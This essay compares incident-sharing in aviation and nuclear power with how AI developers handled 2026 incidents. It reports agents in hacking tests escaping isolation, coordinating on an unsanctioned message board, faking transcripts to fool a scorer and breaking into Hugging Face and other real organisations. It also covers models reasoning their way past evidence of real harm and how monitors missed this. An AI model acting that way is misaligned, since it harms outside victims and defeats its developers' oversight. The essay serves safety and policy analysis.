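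His main concern was training models to pursue results in the world over long periods, for example by running a business. Such training could reward a model for gaining resources and power, and a model with its own long-term goals would have a reason to appear aligned until its developers released it. In early 2024 he had put the chance of a catastrophe from this at 20–25%, and in 2025 he wrote that developers had not yet really encountered the problem. He had lowered his estimate for another danger, that learning to predict text would by itself produce a misaligned model, from 5–10% to 1–5%.

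Though the two men reach different conclusions, Leike also thinks the alignment of a superintelligence is unsolved, because current methods rely on people understanding what models do. He thinks people don't have to solve it directly, but need to build an AI that they can trust and that is as good at alignment research as they are. He thinks they should still be able to check its work because it will be in their own field. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* cites a related view from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try and could fall to 7% with international coordination and much more investment in safety.

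Hubinger supports automated research too, but wants people to keep working on the hard problems themselves. Automated researchers might not be good enough by the time those problems arrive, or might need more time than competing companies will allow. People who haven't worked on a problem would also find it hard to judge an AI's solution.

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model several months after Hubinger and Leike wrote. The account gives Hubinger some support, because a model trained for longer tasks behaved in ways that tests of earlier models had missed. But the model did not appear to have long-term goals of its own. It was trying too hard to finish its assigned work, and it was open about getting round the scanner, so its developers could see the problem and correct it, as Leike would expect.

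Hubinger wants a science of generalisation that uses how developers trained a model to predict how it will behave where nobody can check. He suggests starting with small models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned, because researchers then know the right answer. Developers could test such a theory on frontier models by writing down its predictions before they train the next model and comparing them with the failures they later find.

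## Whether the AI industry learns from its incidents

Developers can compare their predictions with later failures only if they notice the failures, and other companies can learn from those failures only if they hear about them. Airlines and nuclear operators have organisations that detect failures and share what they learn. They set up some of these after accidents that a company could have avoided with information another company already had.

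### How one company's failure becomes a lesson for all

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

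The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents in the United States. It can't make rules or fine anyone, and lawyers can't use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so companies have less reason to hide things from it. Manufacturers and airlines lend it experts, but the board decides what to investigate and publishes its findings without their approval. Regulators and companies have acted on roughly four in five of its recommendations.

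The accident investigation came too late to help the people on the TWA flight, who needed someone to pass on the earlier near miss. In 1975 the FAA began asking pilots to report such events, but many did not trust an agency that could also punish them, so since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the FAA. NASA removes the names from the reports, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports and sends out alerts when they reveal a hazard.

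Near misses become more important as accidents get rarer. In a review for LSE of Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls*, John Downer calculates that at the accident rate of 1929, there would now be more than 7,000 fatal airline crashes a year. With so few crashes to study, airlines have to look for lessons in events where nothing went visibly wrong. An air traffic controller who almost confuses two call signs may never realise how close the aircraft came to disaster. Macrae watched investigators at airlines and safety agencies in Britain and Australia, and found that picking out the reports that mattered took a lot of skilled judgment. Nobody knows how many crashes this work has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control were all improving at the same time.

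American nuclear companies reacted to Three Mile Island in a similar way. The plant's operators had received no clear warning from the earlier event at Davis-Besse, and in December 1979 the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly to circulate such warnings. INPO also sends teams that include staff from other plants to inspect and grade each plant. The grades go to the companies' chief executives and affect what a plant pays for insurance. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s, though government regulators tightened their rules in the same years, so INPO wasn't the only cause. INPO's inspections also missed problems, including an acid leak at Davis-Besse that workers found in 2002 had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid.

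Trevor Kletz, who advised the chemical company ICI on safety, argued in *Lessons from Disaster* (1993) that organisations have no memory. People learn from an accident, but then they retire or change jobs, and years later the same accident happens again in the same company. He advised companies to write the reason for each safety rule beside the rule, to keep telling new staff about old accidents, and never to remove equipment until they know why it is there. Boeing's missing bolts fit his description. AI companies may forget even faster, because within a year they replace the system and many of the people who know it.

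### The warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it had trained to be very persistent and did not plan to release. The models ran as thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and it relied on isolated computers to contain them. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

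Agents from the same research project had been misbehaving for two months by then. On 12 May an agent that could not find a file left a note for other agents on an internal service that supplied them with software. Others answered, and the service became a message board that OpenAI had never intended. OpenAI's staff came across this activity several times:

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
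|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the message board and the hacking test behind it | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | The agents had overloaded the service, and responders found that they had also taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July |
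| 19 July | A security alert showed unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents were back on the internet less than two days after OpenAI rebuilt the service. OpenAI had closed the weakness they used in June, but they found another. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the company's security leaders did not understand what the message board meant when they dealt with the outage. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The warning from May had not spread beyond one team, much as United's warning had not spread beyond one airline.

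Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI announced its own involvement on 21 July.

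### What the investigations found

Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated the attack and published a technical account. OpenAI also let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

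The outsiders also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had broken in to look for answers to the test, and OpenAI's technical report also describes them as searching for solutions. But Wijk and colleagues found that many agents already had a way to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. Hiding the answers better would not have removed that motive. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not in fact check how the agents had got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

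Both investigations found that impossible tasks played a large part. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI also traced part of the cause to its training, which had sometimes rewarded models that got round a restriction and finished their task. This behaviour became more common as training went on.

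Wijk and colleagues had less independence than the NTSB. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, and their investigation was limited to seven questions and a range of dates that the two sides had agreed beforehand. They could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it removed some details of how it had trained the research model. The investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

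The evidence was also less trustworthy than a flight recorder's. Agents had developed ways to fake the record of their own actions to fool the scorer, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained fakes. The fakes that investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out more convincing ones. The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse most of it. Its analysis often favoured the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Six days was also less time than METR thought a full investigation might need. An earlier METR post had proposed also tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs, which METR acknowledged could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

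Among other changes, OpenAI stopped using the research model, used two independent layers of control to cut its riskiest tests off from the internet, and began using AI monitors to read its agents' reasoning during training and testing. The monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something serious. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. That rule directly addresses the 27 June decision to let the test continue. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the estimate comes from a system that OpenAI improved after studying this attack, and the monitors depend on readable reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra already provides less of.

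### Anthropic's and Google's cases

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on 23 July and had found three similar incidents by the next day. Anthropic's models had been doing hacking exercises built by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published the report.

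More cases followed:

| Case | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Who ran or built the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | September | Irregular |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a research model | April to July | 30 July | Irregular |
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | OpenAI |
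| Claude Mythos 5 in a British government test | By early August | 4 August | AISI |
| Google, Gemini | By September | September | Irregular |

Anthropic discovered the January case only because it was collecting transcripts for METR and found some that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In the British test, AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model took actions that nobody had authorised. The security-ratings site Rankiteo reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during an exercise by Irregular, again because a configuration error left internet access open.

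Anthropic also corrected its first explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. It later reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it carried on until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that the company had relied too heavily on the model's own account of its beliefs. In a simulated repeat of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

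One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident for a similar reason. It reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, and because of that reasoning it classified the systems as simulated. Another monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

### Whether anyone could have learned in time

Anthropic's incident in January happened almost six months before the attack on Hugging Face. If Anthropic had found it within a few weeks and told other developers, OpenAI would have had until July to check whether its own tests were properly sealed and monitored. The warning might not have been enough, because OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment while Anthropic's found an open one, but real-time monitoring would have helped in both cases. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US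 Congress, complained that the earliest known incident, then thought to date from April, had gone undetected for about three months, whereas the January incident went undetected for about seven months.

By spring, Anthropic had training experience that was directly relevant to OpenAI, but it did not publish it until 31 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of training on one model because the model was learning to cheat. In April it froze its training tasks for about a month to repair them, and it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults, including some that a model could pass by cheating. In May and June, OpenAI was training the research model that later attacked Hugging Face, and some of that model's tasks rewarded the same sort of cheating. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have acted on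 Anthropic's experience if it had been published earlier. Competing companies usually keep this kind of information about training secret.

Companies learned much faster once the attack was public. Anthropic needed three days after OpenAI's announcement to find its own incidents, and it paused its hacking tests. It then drew up rules for every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models without the usual hacking safeguards:

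- Testers must confirm that the test environment is sealed before each test begins.
- They must check that the tasks can be solved.
- They must tell the model what it may not do, instead of telling it what it supposedly can't do.
- They must monitor it throughout and stop it if it leaves the exercise.

The second rule would have removed many of the tasks that set off the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic also used details of OpenAI's incident in an experiment. It deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that could be passed by cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the attack. The model broke out and attacked other simulated systems, while Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly. As happens in aviation, one company used another's failure to design a test, and it did so in less than six weeks.

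Irregular, the shared testing company, could have spread the lesson further, because a supplier that makes the same mistake for several customers can also correct it for all of them. Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on 27 July. If the Google exercise took place after that, the lesson had not spread even within Irregular. If it took place before, Google's case went undisclosed for at least seven weeks after Irregular knew that its exercises could have this fault.

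No AI body does the work of ASRS or INPO. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, got its members to agree in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, but Anthropic checked its tests because of OpenAI's public announcement. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (OECD, 2026), has a summary written by AI. The monitor is based on news reports, so no one can learn from it about an incident that a company has not disclosed.

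### OpenAI's September incident

The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run reached a chatbot outside the company, although the run was supposed to have restricted internet access. OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models.

The agent took a different route from the one in July, so the technical fault was different, but the general failure was the same because OpenAI had again relied on a barrier that an agent could get round. OpenAI's long-running model had also found a way out of a sandbox earlier in the year. The August report had promised several independent barriers, but four weeks later they either failed to contain this agent or were not yet in place for this run.

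OpenAI's response had improved. In June, its staff saw agents using the message board and let the test continue. In September, the company stopped the run and then much of its other work. OpenAI seems to have learned more quickly to take escapes seriously than to prevent them.

### Reporting laws and outside evaluators

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the legal definition mostly covers accidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt, an incident generally counts only if a model deceived its developer to undermine the developer's controls, the deception happened outside a test meant to provoke it, and it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents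 in July tried to deceive an automated scorer, so lawyers could argue either way about whether that incident counts. A similar definition in aviation would have left out United's near miss at Dulles.

The deadline also starts only when a company discovers the incident, so it would not have revealed Anthropic's January case any sooner. California will publish anonymous summaries once a year from 2027. These may show long-term patterns, but developers would wait much longer for a warning than Anthropic waited for OpenAI's warning.

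The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Under the accompanying code of practice, they should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. It is less clear how these rules apply to a research model that its developer never releases, like the main one in the Hugging Face attack.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois will require audits from 2028. Of these laws, only California's and the EU's applied in 2026. Audits could find problems that a company has overlooked, which reporting rules can't do. But most of the models involved in the 2026 incidents will probably be out of use by the time Illinois's audits begin.

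In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to have outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Nuclear power offers a good precedent, as the US regulator has stationed inspectors at every plant since the late 1970s, but those inspectors have a legal right to be there, while a company can end a voluntary arrangement or restrict what evaluators see. Anthropic's agreement with METR about its four incidents goes further than OpenAI's six days. It runs for eight weeks with an option to extend, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information.

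On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. INPO also began as a voluntary body, but the nuclear companies had stronger reasons to cooperate. Most of them had a local monopoly on electricity, so they lost nothing by helping each other, and each knew that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a detailed account of a training failure may help a rival.

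### Competition and Anthropic's pause commitment

The same competition affects how long a company will stop work to correct a fault. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' abilities. It removed that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause on its own unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports instead.

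Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It also said that tests for dangerous abilities often gave unclear results, and that no single company could meet the policy's strictest security requirements without help from governments or the rest of the industry. The argument about competitors is reasonable, but every company can use it to justify continuing, and together they may then take a risk that none of them would choose if the others agreed to stop.

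Anthropic still paused work after removing the promise. It froze its training tasks in April, stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. These pauses were expensive, so commercial pressure does not always prevent them. Anthropic has also admitted that by spring it was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them, and that its reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about faulty tasks.

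Known safeguards can also go unused for a long time. Anthropic already had filters meant to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons, and it knew why they were necessary. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on conversations with contractors for eleven months, a gap Anthropic disclosed in August.

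When the Federal Aviation Administration grounds a type of aircraft, no American airline can gain customers by continuing to fly it. AI developers have no equivalent, so a company that stops to fix a dangerous fault has to accept that its competitors may carry on. In August, Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to slow down together.
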